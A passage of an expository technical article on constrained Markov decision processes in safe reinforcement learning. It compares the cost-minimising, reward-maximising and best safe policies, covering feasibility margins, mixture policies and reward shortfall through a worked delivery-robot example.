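# Cost-minimising, reward-maximising and safe policies in constrained Markov decision processes

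## The constrained decision problem and its three reference policies

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty, earning reward and incurring cost. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below a fixed limit. Cost can stand for anything a designer wants to limit. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples: the average power that a wireless system radiates, which affects users' health and battery life, and how often a self-driving car brakes or accelerates, which affects passengers' comfort.

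A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Three policies serve as reference points for any constrained decision problem: the one with the least cost, the one with the most reward, and the one with the most reward among those that keep cost within the limit. The differences in reward and cost between them determine how much the limit reduces the achievable reward and, when the agent has to learn by trial and error, how much room it has for mistakes.

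The model came out of operations research. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) studied processes that accumulate both a reward and a cost at each decision. It sought the highest long-run average reward among policies whose long-run average cost stays under a given value with probability one, which is stricter than limiting the expected cost. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low loss probabilities and high throughput, who minimises one cost subject to limits on the others.

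Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from experience, was slow to adopt CMDPs. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted that they "have not been very popular in RL" and explained that linear programming solves small CMDPs with known models, but it was unclear how to extend this to unknown models or to very large or continuous ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now describes the CMDP as the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning, and papers on new algorithms, such as *SGPC* (2026), routinely start from it.

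### States, policies and two totals

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a) at each step.

A policy, written π, usually takes the form of a table: for each state, a probability for each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in every state, and a randomised policy spreads it somewhere. A stationary policy keeps the same table from the first step to the last. The expected total reward of a policy is

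R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E averages over the luck in the transitions and in the policy's own random choices, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many papers drop the discounting and stop after a fixed number of steps, which they call an episode. The definitions below work the same way in both versions.

A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) to every step. Summing it in the same way gives the expected total cost, C(π), and the problem becomes

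maximise R(π) over all policies, subject to C(π) ≤ b

where b is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Bura and colleagues call such a policy safe, and "safe" has that sense here, although it is weaker than the everyday word, since a single run of a safe policy may cost more than b. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem with several costs and a separate limit on each. One cost is enough to show how the three policies relate.

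Keeping cost separate from reward lets a designer state how much cost is acceptable, without having to guess what penalty to subtract from the reward to keep cost at that level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with penalties using a collision that carries a penalty of −100. An agent may still choose the collision if it expects to gain more than 100 in reward elsewhere, or if the designer scaled the penalty badly.

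### The three policies, and a robot to try them on

The cost-minimising policy, π_c, has the lowest expected cost of all policies. The reward-maximising policy, π_r, has the highest expected reward of all policies. The safe optimum, π_s, has the highest expected reward among the feasible policies.

Finding π_c or π_r is an ordinary MDP problem, because each involves only one of the two totals. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, as Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) note in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. For the safe optimum, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) credits Altman's book with the basic result that if any feasible policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal among the feasible ones. Unlike π_c and π_r, that policy may have to randomise.

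Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes, and a route's cost is the expected number of times the robot passes too close to a person. The detour has reward 2 and cost 1, the corridor has reward 6 and cost 3, and the shortcut has reward 10 and cost 8. The cost limit is 5. The detour is therefore the cost-minimising policy π_c, and the shortcut is the reward-maximising policy π_r. If the robot always had to take the same route, its best choice within the limit would be the corridor, which would leave 2 units of permitted cost unused.

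Any of the three policies may be a set of tied policies. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining both the reward maximisers and the constrained optima as sets. Cost minimisers all have the same cost but can differ in reward, and reward maximisers can likewise differ in cost. If the robot had a second shortcut with reward 10 and cost 9, it would have two reward-maximising routes that break the limit by different amounts. The sensible convention is to use the reward maximiser with the lowest cost, since it has the best chance of being safe.

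Notation varies between papers. Fan and colleagues write J_r and J_c for total reward and total cost, and d for the cost limit. Vaswani and colleagues treat c as a second reward whose total must be at least b, and Bura and colleagues treat r as a cost to minimise. The most misleading notation is in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), where π_c* denotes the optimal policy of the constrained problem (π_s here), not the cost minimiser.

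### Mixture policies

The robot can do better than the corridor by tossing a coin. A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random before the first step, with fixed weights, and follows it to the end. Suppose it picks π₁ with probability w and π₂ otherwise. Once the coin has landed, the expected reward is either R(π₁) or R(π₂), so before it lands the expected reward is

R(mixture) = w R(π₁) + (1 − w) R(π₂)

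and the same argument gives C(mixture) = w C(π₁) + (1 − w) C(π₂). Reward and cost are both plain weighted averages.

Let the robot take the shortcut with probability w and the corridor otherwise. Its expected cost is 3 + 5w and its expected reward is 6 + 4w. The cost reaches the limit of 5 at w = 0.4, where the reward is 7.6. So a robot that takes the shortcut on 40% of deliveries is safe in the sense defined above, and earns 1.6 more reward on average than one that always takes the corridor.

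No other mixture does better within the limit. All three routes satisfy R ≤ 3.6 + 0.8C. The corridor and the shortcut satisfy it with equality, while the detour earns 2 against a bound of 4.4. Averaging preserves the inequality, so every mixture satisfies it too, and with C at most 5 the reward is at most 3.6 + 4 = 7.6. A mixture of the detour and the shortcut that also reaches the cost limit earns only about 6.6.

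| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 | 1 | π_c |
| Corridor | 6 | 3 | best single safe route |
| Shortcut | 10 | 8 | π_r |
| 60% corridor, 40% shortcut | 7.6 | 5 | π_s |

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) plots each policy as a point, with reward on one axis and cost on the other. The robot's three routes are the corners of a triangle, and mixtures of them fill the triangle. The cost limit is a straight line across it. The safe optimum is where that line crosses the side joining the corridor and the shortcut. It uses the full cost limit of 5 because a policy below the limit could gain reward by taking the shortcut slightly more often.

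Kushwaha and colleagues introduce randomised optimal policies for problems with multiple constraints, but in the robot example one constraint is enough to require randomising. For long-run average cost, *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011) gives mild conditions under which m constraints require a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies, and Guo and Zhang prove a similar result for continuous-time processes. With one constraint, that means at most two policies, such as the robot's corridor and shortcut. For total expected cost, Altman (1998) gives a linear programme that computes such optimal mixtures.

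Someone who dislikes the idea of one coin toss at the start can spread the randomness over the run instead. The tool for this is the occupancy measure of a policy, ρ_π(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Reward is linear in it:

R(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × the sum over all s and a of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

and cost has the same form with c in place of r. Fan and colleagues rely on the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of stationary policies form a convex set. A weighted average of two of them is therefore the occupancy measure of some third stationary policy, and this third policy has exactly the reward and the cost of the mixture. Linearity is also what makes linear programming work here: the unknowns are the numbers ρ(s, a), and the cost limit is one more linear inequality. The usual alternative, dynamic programming,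 builds the best policy state by state, and Bura and colleagues point out that the equation behind it has no counterpart for CMDPs. Whether a risk is worth taking in one state depends on how much cost the policy runs up in all the others.

Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not give the equivalent stationary policy. Suppose an agent starts in one room and can enter a second, which contains a button. One policy enters and presses the button, and another stays put but would not press the button if it were inside. An even mixture of the two presses the button half the time. Averaging state by state gives an agent that enters half the time and, once inside, presses half the time, so it presses the button in only a quarter of its runs. The correct stationary policy enters half the time and then always presses, because only the first policy reaches the second room. *Constrained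 discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that M constraints require at most M more actions than a deterministic stationary policy uses, so with one constraint the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

### Three distances

Three numbers measure how far apart the reference policies lie, and each has a value for the robot.

- The feasibility margin, ζ = b − C(π_c), is the most slack that any policy can leave under the limit: 5 − 1 = 4.
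- The reward shortfall, R(π_r) − R(π_s), is the reward that the agent gives up because of the limit: 10 − 7.6 = 2.4.
- The excess cost, C(π_r) − b, is the amount by which the reward-maximising policy breaks the limit: 8 − 5 = 3.

The margin has many names. Vaswani and colleagues call it the Slater constant, after Slater's condition in optimisation theory, which requires some candidate to be strictly within the constraints. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) uses "Slater gaps" for margins of this kind, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) describes it as the margin by which the "most feasible" solution meets the constraints. If the margin is positive, some policy stays strictly under the limit. If it is zero, only the cost-minimising policies are safe, and if it is negative, no policy is safe. The closest established term for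 the excess cost is the "constraint residual" of Fan and colleagues, which is C(π) − b for any policy π and equals the excess cost when π is π_r.

People use "feasibility gap" loosely for more than one of these distances, so the phrase can mislead. The margin and the excess are amounts of cost, while the shortfall is an amount of reward, and each can change without the other two changing. For example, closing the detour makes the corridor the cheapest route, which reduces the margin from 4 to 2. The shortfall and the excess stay the same because the safe optimum never used the detour. Raising the shortcut's reward from 10 to 12 instead increases the shortfall from 2.4 to 3.6 but doesn't change the margin or the excess.

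### The order of the three policies

Whenever a safe policy exists, the three reference policies fall into a fixed order:

R(π_c) ≤ R(π_s) ≤ R(π_r)  and  C(π_c) ≤ C(π_s) ≤ b

If a safe policy exists, then π_c is also safe, because by definition no policy has a lower cost. The reward of π_s is therefore at least as high as that of π_c, and the reward of π_r is at least as high as that of any policy. By definition, π_s also meets the cost limit.

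For the robot, the two chains are 2 ≤ 7.6 ≤ 10 and 1 ≤ 5 ≤ 5. Ties make no difference because the argument holds for any member of each set. The second chain omits the cost of π_r because it can be above or below b. With a limit of 9, the shortcut would be safe, so the robot would always take it and the shortfall would be zero. The condition at the start is also needed, because with a limit of 0.5 even the detour would exceed it and no π_s would exist.

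## When a safe policy exists at all

A constrained problem has a safe policy exactly when its cost-minimising policy, π_c, is safe, because no policy has a lower cost than π_c. This means that C(π_c) ≤ b, or equivalently that the feasibility margin ζ is zero or more.

Before attempting the constrained problem, an engineer who knows the transition probabilities can check whether a safe policy exists by solving one ordinary MDP that minimises cost, ignoring reward, and comparing the minimum with the cost limit. Randomising between policies cannot change the result, because a mixture never has a lower expected cost than the lowest-cost policy in it.

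The delivery robot shows all three possible outcomes as its cost limit changes.

| Cost limit b | Margin ζ | Safe policies | Safe optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | none | none |
| 1 | 0 | the detour | the detour, reward 2 |
| 5 | 4 | the detour, the corridor and many mixtures | 60% corridor, 40% shortcut, reward 7.6 |

With a limit of 1, the detour's expected cost equals the limit, but taking the corridor with any probability w > 0 raises the expected cost to 1 + 2w, which exceeds it. The robot must therefore always take the detour, so π_c and π_s are the same policy.

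### Slater's condition

With one constraint, Slater's condition requires that some policy has C(π) < b, which is true exactly when the margin is positive. The robot example satisfies the condition when the limit is 5 but not when it is 1, although a safe policy exists in both cases.

A zero margin matters more for some methods than for others. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents an algorithm for problems with known transition probabilities. If the constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, as ordinary cost limits are, the algorithm provably converges whenever a safe policy exists, even with zero margin. The proof requires strict feasibility only for nonlinear constraints, such as a rule that keeps the agent's occupancy measure within a fixed distance of an expert's.

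Approximate methods have more trouble when the margin is zero, because the slightest overestimate of cost makes a feasible problem look infeasible. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) covers limits that must hold under the worst of several possible transition models. Its main theorem assumes strict feasibility and a known margin. Without those assumptions, the paper guarantees only that the violation is at most a chosen tolerance ε after a number of iterations that grows as 1/ε⁴. A positive margin also bounds the Lagrange multiplier, and its size determines how much data strictly safe learning needs. Later sections cover both.

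The formula for the margin depends on a paper's sign convention. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, cap a cost at b and define the margin as the largest achievable value of b minus the cost, which matches the definition here. Vaswani and colleagues require a "constraint reward" to total at least b, so their margin is the highest achievable total minus b.

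Subtracting cost from a constant converts one form into the other. Suppose the robot's constraint reward is a clearance score equal to 10 minus its cost. The detour, corridor and shortcut then score 9, 7 and 2, and "cost at most 5" becomes "clearance at least 5". The margin is still 9 − 5 = 4, but raising b now tightens the constraint, whereas it would loosen a cost limit.

### Several limits at once

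With several costs C₁, C₂, … and limits b₁, b₂, …, a policy leaves a separate slack bᵢ − Cᵢ(π) under each limit. Its tightest constraint is the one with the smallest slack. The margin becomes the largest value that any single policy can achieve for that smallest slack:

ζ = max over π of [ min over i of ( bᵢ − Cᵢ(π) ) ]

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) define the margin this way in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) use the same definition with the signs reversed in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. A policy that respects every limit exists exactly when this joint margin is zero or more, and Slater's condition holds when the margin is positive.

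A safe policy must meet every limit at once, and there may be no such policy even when each limit can be met on its own. Suppose an agent chooses between action A, with costs (0, 2), and action B, with costs (2, 0), and both limits are 0.5. Always choosing A meets the first limit with 0.5 to spare, and always choosing B does the same for the second, so each limit has a margin of 0.5 on its own. An agent that chooses A with probability w has expected costs of 2(1 − w) and 2w. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1 and the smaller slack is at most −0.5. An even mixture achieves this bound, so the joint margin is −0.5, and no policy is safe because the margin is negative.

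The proof works because the two costs always total 2, while the two limits total only 1. Whenever cost limits conflict, there is a similar proof in which some weighted sum of the costs, with no negative weights, exceeds the same weighted sum of the limits under every policy. Given the weights, anyone can check this by solving an ordinary MDP with the weighted cost. Grontas and colleagues prove a geometric version, in which a flat surface separates the occupancy measures the agent can achieve from those the constraints allow. Their algorithm finds the direction of that surface as a by-product.

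With several limits, it is also possible that every safe policy has to randomise. With a single limit, some deterministic policy is safe whenever any policy is. If both limits in the example are raised to 1.5, always choosing A still breaks the second limit and always choosing B still breaks the first, so any safe policy must randomise. An even mixture of A and B is safe, since it costs (1, 1) and leaves a slack of 0.5 under both limits.

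The size of the joint margin depends on the units of the costs, but its sign does not. If a designer records the second cost in units a tenth as large, action A costs 20 on that scale and the limit becomes 15. The joint margin rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, although the same policies are safe. With known transition probabilities, a linear programme over occupancy measures can find the joint margin by including one extra unknown, t, and maximising it while each cost plus t stays within its limit.

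### Idle policies, ties and limits of zero

A cost-minimising policy may do nothing useful. Suppose the robot can also stay in its depot, with reward 0 and cost 0. A safe policy then exists for every limit of zero or more. With a limit of 5, the margin rises from 4 to 5, but the safe optimum still earns 7.6. The idle option does help with a limit of 0.5, which no policy could meet before. The robot can now make half its deliveries, all by the detour, and earn 1 on average.

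Stradi and colleagues assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, arguing that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot but much less so for a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous.

A designer can add a limit that rules out idleness, but then a safe policy is no longer guaranteed to exist. Grontas and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to cross a 25 × 25 grid containing 45 obstacles. They limited collisions and also capped the discounted share of time before arrival at 0.9, where 1 means that the agent never arrives. The arrival limit was easy to meet on its own, because an agent that ignored the obstacles scored 0.396. A policy could meet both limits when the collision limit was 2 × 10⁻⁴, but no policy could when it was 2 × 10⁻⁵.

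Ties among cost minimisers affect reward, but not whether a safe policy exists. If the robot had a second detour with cost 1 and reward 3, both detours would be safe under a limit of 1, and the safe optimum would be the one that earns 3. So π_c should be the most rewarding of the cost minimisers. Finding it requires solving two ordinary MDPs. The first identifies which actions in each state are compatible with the lowest possible cost, and the second maximises reward using only those actions. Some deterministic policy is therefore a safe optimum when a single limit has zero margin.

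If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, no policy can stay strictly under the limit, so the margin is zero or below and Slater's condition fails. This is awkward because a zero limit expresses one of the most natural safety requirements, "never do this". When the model is known, the problem is still easy to solve. A non-negative cost with an expected total of zero must be zero with probability one, so the designer can delete every action that risks a cost, or that leads to a state where a cost is unavoidable, and solve what remains as an ordinary MDP. But learning algorithms whose guarantees assume a positive margin lose those guarantees. Replacing the zero with a small positive limit restores them if a zero-cost policy exists, but also permits an occasional violation.

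### What to do when no policy is safe

An agent may still have to act when no policy can meet its limits. Grontas and colleagues note that few works address such infeasible CMDPs. Two notable responses are to minimise the violation before considering reward, or to let the agent relax the limit and penalise it for doing so.

For a single limit, minimising the violation before maximising reward means following the cost-minimising policy with the highest reward. The robot with a limit of 0.5 takes the detour and exceeds the limit by 0.5. With several limits, the designer must define "smallest violation". In the example with two actions and limits of 0.5, only the even mixture minimises the larger of the two violations. If the designer adds the violations instead, every policy that chooses A between 25% and 75% of the time ties for the smallest total.

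Grontas and colleagues measure constraint violation as a distance between occupancy measures. Their algorithm alternates between solving a modified MDP and moving the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. If no policy satisfies them, the gap between the results of the two steps converges to the smallest shift of the constraints that would make the problem feasible, which shows a designer how to relax them. For ordinary cost limits, the policy also converges to the best policy for the shifted problem. The algorithm reports infeasibility when its occupancy measure has almost stopped changing but still violates a constraint.

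This approach suits a limit that the designer means literally, and with one constraint it needs no extra settings. Its weakness is that it puts any reduction in violation, however small, ahead of any amount of reward. If the robot had another route with cost 0.99 and reward 0, it would abandon the detour, losing 2 units of reward to reduce cost by 0.01. In the infeasible grid problem with an arrival limit of 0.9, the agent mostly just avoided the obstacles and headed for its destination only if it ended up nearby.

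Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take the other approach. They consider problems where nobody has identified the right limits before training, and they search for the policy and the limits together. If ξ is the amount by which the agent relaxes a limit and h(ξ) is the price, the problem takes the form

maximise R(π) − h(ξ) over policies and ξ ≥ 0, subject to C(π) ≤ b + ξ

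*Resilient Constrained Learning* applies the same idea to machine learning more broadly, weighing the performance gained by relaxing a requirement against a user-defined cost.

Suppose the robot has a cost limit of 0.5 and incurs a penalty of h(ξ) = ξ² for exceeding it by ξ. Its best policy takes the detour on 75% of deliveries and the corridor on 25%, for a reward of 3 and a cost of 1.5. This exceeds the limit by 1, so the penalty is 1 and the net reward is 2, compared with 1.75 for the detour alone. If the penalty is halved to ξ²/2, the robot takes the corridor on 75% of deliveries and exceeds the limit by 2. Using a penalty avoids the extreme trade-offs of minimising violation first, but the designer has to choose it, which brings back much of the guesswork about penalties that a cost limit was meant to remove.

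A badly shaped penalty also causes unnecessary violations. With the original limit of 5, the robot has plenty of safe policies. Under the penalty ξ², it still relaxes the limit by 0.4, because the first small relaxations are barely penalised and each extra unit of permitted cost adds 0.8 in reward. Its reward minus the penalty is 7.76, compared with 7.6 for the best safe policy. A flat penalty of 1 per unit would have kept the robot within the limit, because it exceeds the 0.8 gained. With a limit of 0.5, a flat penalty above 2 per unit makes the robot choose the detour, as it does when minimising violation takes priority. Relaxation therefore makes most sense when the limit was a rough guess, and a designer who wants it only as a fallback should first test whether a safe policy exists.

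### Estimating the margin from data

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the margin is unknown too. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it with a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. With one constraint, they estimate the best achievable constraint reward, which is the optimal value of an ordinary MDP, and subtract b. A smaller margin needs a more accurate estimate, so the required accuracy isn't known in advance.

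Their procedure avoids this problem by working in rounds. Each round estimates the best constraint reward to within ζᵢ, with high probability. ζᵢ starts at 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total when each step earns at most 1, and halves every round. Because the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ζᵢ², each round needs roughly four times as many samples as the one before. The procedure stops once the estimated best constraint reward differs from b by at least 9ζᵢ, and it uses that difference as its estimate of the margin.

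The error is then at most a ninth of the estimate, and so at most an eighth of the true margin. The paper states looser bounds, 20% in the appendix theorem and a factor of 2 in the main text. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples for each state and action grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ζ²).

Suppose the robot's clearance scores range from 0 to 10, with the required score of 5 and the margin of 4. The accuracy halves each round, from 10 in the first to 0.625 in the fifth and 0.3125 in the sixth. Stopping in the fifth round would require an estimated distance of about 5.6, which exceeds the margin. In the sixth round it requires only about 2.8, and the procedure stops. A margin of 0.04 would need about 10,000 times as many samples.

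If the margin were exactly zero, the procedure would never stop, because the estimated distance from b would always stay within ζᵢ. It would stop for an infeasible problem, because the stopping rule ignores the sign of the distance, and an estimate below b would then show that no policy is safe. Sampling can therefore show that a safe policy exists with a positive margin, or that none exists, but it cannot confirm a margin of exactly zero.

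With several constraints, the policy with the largest joint slack is not generally the solution of an ordinary MDP with a known reward, so the one-constraint procedure does not carry over directly. Buckley and colleagues describe the joint margin as hard to estimate in practice and leave quantifying that difficulty to future work. Their algorithm can instead use any positive lower bound on the margin, such as a strictly safe policy's smallest slack across the constraints, but it then needs more samples.

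Stradi and colleagues find such a policy through direct interaction, without a simulator. They run two learning algorithms against each other, one choosing policies to reduce the violation and the other choosing the constraint those policies violate most. Each algorithm's average performance is guaranteed to approach that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and a stopping rule based on these guarantees determines when the resulting policy is reliable enough. The agent may violate the constraints during this search, but the number of episodes the search takes does not grow with the length of the whole run.

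## When the best safe policy earns less than the unconstrained best

If a safe policy exists, the reward shortfall is positive exactly when every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit. If some reward maximiser is safe, no other safe policy can earn more, so it is also a safe optimum and the shortfall is zero. Conversely, if the shortfall is zero, the safe policy π_s earns as much as any policy can, so it is a reward maximiser that keeps within the limit.

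When several policies tie for the highest reward, the best safe policy earns less only if all of them are unsafe. Suppose the cost limit is 8.5 and the delivery robot has a second shortcut with reward 10 and cost 9. That shortcut is unsafe, but the robot can still earn 10 safely by taking the original one, which costs 8. From here on, π_r denotes the reward maximiser with the lowest cost, so an engineer only needs to check that one policy.

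### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues (2022), who study safe policies that receive disturbed observations, call a policy π tempting if it earns more than the safe optimum π_s, so that R(π) > R(π_s). They prove that every tempting policy is unsafe, because π_s is by definition the most rewarding safe policy. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. This happens exactly when the shortfall is positive, because π_r is tempting whenever any policy is.

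An unsafe policy is not always tempting. With a cost limit of 5, the robot's best safe policy, π_s, earns 7.6. If the robot takes the shortcut on 60% of deliveries and the detour on the rest, its cost is 5.2, which breaks the limit, but it earns only 6.8, less than π_s. An even split between the shortcut and the corridor has a cost of 5.5 and is tempting because it earns 8, more than π_s.

Without tempting policies, the cost limit does not change the solution. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* that an agent can then solve the problem by maximising reward alone. Liu and colleagues restrict this claim to cases where only the final policy has to be safe. During training, the agent may still try policies with high cost and low reward.

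When the limit applies to discounted total cost, every policy is guaranteed to be safe only if the limit is at least the largest step cost divided by 1 − γ. Liu and colleagues argue that every policy is safe, and the problem cannot be tempting, if the limit exceeds the largest cost of any single step. That is not enough for a limit on total cost. If each step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted total can reach 100, so some policies may break a limit of 2. A problem can also be non-tempting when some policies are unsafe, since it is enough for π_r to be safe.

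Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who slightly alters what the agent observes to raise its reward as much as possible. If the attack raises the reward of an optimal safe policy at all, the resulting behaviour is tempting, meaning that it earns more than any safe policy can, and is therefore unsafe. An operator who watches only for a drop in task performance would miss the attack.

### The two critical limits

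Whether an environment is tempting depends on the limit b. The two thresholds are C(π_c), the lowest attainable cost, and C(π_r), the lowest cost among reward-maximising policies. For the robot, they are 1 and 8.

| Cost limit b | Safe policy exists | Reward shortfall | Safe optimum spends the whole limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | no | undefined | – |
| From 1 to just under 8 | yes | positive | always |
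| 8 or more | yes | zero | not necessarily |

Between the two critical limits, reward trades off against cost along a curve that the next section describes. This range disappears if one policy has both the lowest cost and the highest reward. If the detour earned 11, for example, the robot would lose no reward under any limit of 1 or more, and no policy could meet a lower limit.

### Why the safe optimum spends the whole limit

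Fan and colleagues prove that in the trade-off range every safe optimum has an expected cost of exactly b. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which the agent may use any stationary policy, including a randomised one. They argue by contradiction. If a safe optimum had an expected cost below b, they could use the slack to build a better safe policy.

1. Suppose that C(π_s) < b.
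2. Then π_r earns strictly more than π_s. If they earned the same, π_s would be a safe reward maximiser, and the limit would lie outside the trade-off range.
3. Let the agent follow π_r with probability w and π_s otherwise. Its expected reward is R(π_s) + w [R(π_r) − R(π_s)], which is higher than R(π_s) for every w above zero.
4. Its expected cost is C(π_s) + w [C(π_r) − C(π_s)]. This reaches b when w = [b − C(π_s)] / [C(π_r) − C(π_s)], a number between 0 and 1 because C(π_s) < b < C(π_r).
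5. Some stationary policy has the same reward and cost as this mixture, because the occupancy measures of stationary policies form a convex set.
6. That policy is safe and earns more than π_s, which contradicts the definition of π_s. So no safe optimum has any slack.

The proof in the paper's appendix is the better one to use, because the main text misprints a reward as a cost in step 3.

The converse of the theorem is false. The mixture of the detour and the shortcut with a cost of 5 reaches the limit but earns about 1 unit less than the best safe policy. Mixing with π_r improves any safe policy whose cost is below the limit, but it doesn't necessarily produce the best one.

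The theorem also does not extend to limits above the trade-off range. With a limit of 9, the robot always takes the shortcut and stays 1 unit below the limit, because no policy earns more. With several cost limits, the same argument proves only that a safe optimal policy reaches at least one of them. The weight on π_r can increase until the mixture reaches one limit, when its other costs may still be below their limits.

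### A bound on the shortfall

Mixing also gives an upper bound on the shortfall that depends only on π_c and π_r, which an engineer can find by solving ordinary MDPs. For a limit in the trade-off range, let the agent follow π_r with probability

w = [b − C(π_c)] / [C(π_r) − C(π_c)]

and π_c otherwise. The expected cost is exactly b, so the mixture is safe, and π_s must earn at least as much as the mixture does:

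R(π_s) ≥ R(π_c) + w [R(π_r) − R(π_c)]

Subtracting both sides from R(π_r) leaves (1 − w) [R(π_r) − R(π_c)] on the right, and substituting for w gives

shortfall ≤ [(C(π_r) − b) / (C(π_r) − C(π_c))] × [R(π_r) − R(π_c)]

The fraction is the excess cost divided by the sum of the excess cost and the feasibility margin. For the robot, the bound is (3/7) × 8, or about 3.43, and the true shortfall is 2.4. The shortfall is smaller than the bound because the corridor earns more than a mixture of the detour and the shortcut with the same cost. If the corridor were closed, the shortfall would equal the bound.

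Any other safe policy can replace π_c in this argument. Using the corridor policy gives a bound of (3/5) × 4 = 2.4, which equals the actual shortfall. A poor choice of policy loosens the bound. For example, if the robot can stay in its depot with no reward and no cost, staying there becomes π_c and the bound rises to 3.75, although the shortfall has not changed. It makes sense to try every safe policy whose reward and cost are known and keep the smallest bound.

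There is no matching lower bound. If the corridor earned 9.9 instead of 6, the safe optimum would earn 9.94, the shortfall would be 0.06, and the excess cost would still be 3. A reward-maximising policy can therefore exceed the limit by a lot even when obeying it would sacrifice almost no reward.

### When the agent cannot mix

A robot that must take the same route every time cannot use any of these mixtures. Its best safe choice is the corridor, which leaves 2 of the 5 permitted units unused and increases the shortfall from 2.4 to 4. This shortfall exceeds the bound of 3.43 because the bound also relies on a mixture.

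There are good reasons to accept a lower reward in exchange for a deterministic policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) illustrates the problem with random policies using a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that deterministic policies are preferred in medical decision-making even if they are suboptimal. The 2022 paper also measured the loss in problems where the agent has only indirect evidence of the state. Requiring determinism made some policies substantially worse, but the loss was smaller for the 4×3 benchmark problem when the process ran indefinitely.

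This variation is expected, because with one constraint and finitely many states and actions, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state. If it instead always takes the action there that leads to the lower total cost, its policy is deterministic and still safe. It loses little reward if it rarely visits that state. The robot loses a lot because its only decision is the one it needs to randomise.

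Linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem. The 2024 paper proves that a near-optimal deterministic policy can still be found in polynomial time.

In many continuous problems, the best safe deterministic policy earns as much as the best safe randomised one. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no single state has a positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next one. Deterministic policies can then achieve every combination of reward and cost that randomised policies can, because chance variation in the state can replace a coin toss. Suppose the robot starts at a random point along a one-metre loading bay,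 and its starting point doesn't affect the reward or cost of any route. It can take the shortcut from the first 40 centimetres and the corridor from the rest, which is a deterministic rule with a reward of 7.6 and a cost of 5.

Rozada and colleagues consider their assumption mild, since physical systems usually have random disturbances. It may not satisfy people who want determinism for the sake of predictability, because a robot whose route depends on differences of centimetres is as hard for someone standing in the shortcut to predict as one that chooses at random.

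#### Neural-network policies

A neural network policy can also leave part of the limit unused, even if it randomises. The mixing proof assumes that the agent can use the mixture or a single policy with the same reward and cost. A network of a given size may not be able to represent such a policy, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally produce one. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) states that the sets of policies that deep networks can represent are often nonconvex.

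A hypothetical network has one adjustable weight. As the weight increases, the cost rises steadily from 1 to 8, while the reward climbs to 6 at a cost of 3, dips to 5 at a cost of 5, and then climbs to 10 at a cost of 8. With a cost limit of 5, the best safe setting has a cost of 3 and a reward of 6. As in the deterministic case, its cost is 2 below the limit and its reward is 4 below the unconstrained best.

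Fan and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They show that if some setting of the network's weights earns as much as the true safe optimum, then every best safe setting spends the whole limit. They also calculate what an agent can gain from a small amount of slack. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, meaning the directions in which small changes to the weights raise each of them fastest. A step along g_c that uses up a fraction β of the slack changes the reward by approximately

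β × slack × (g_r · g_c) / |g_c|²

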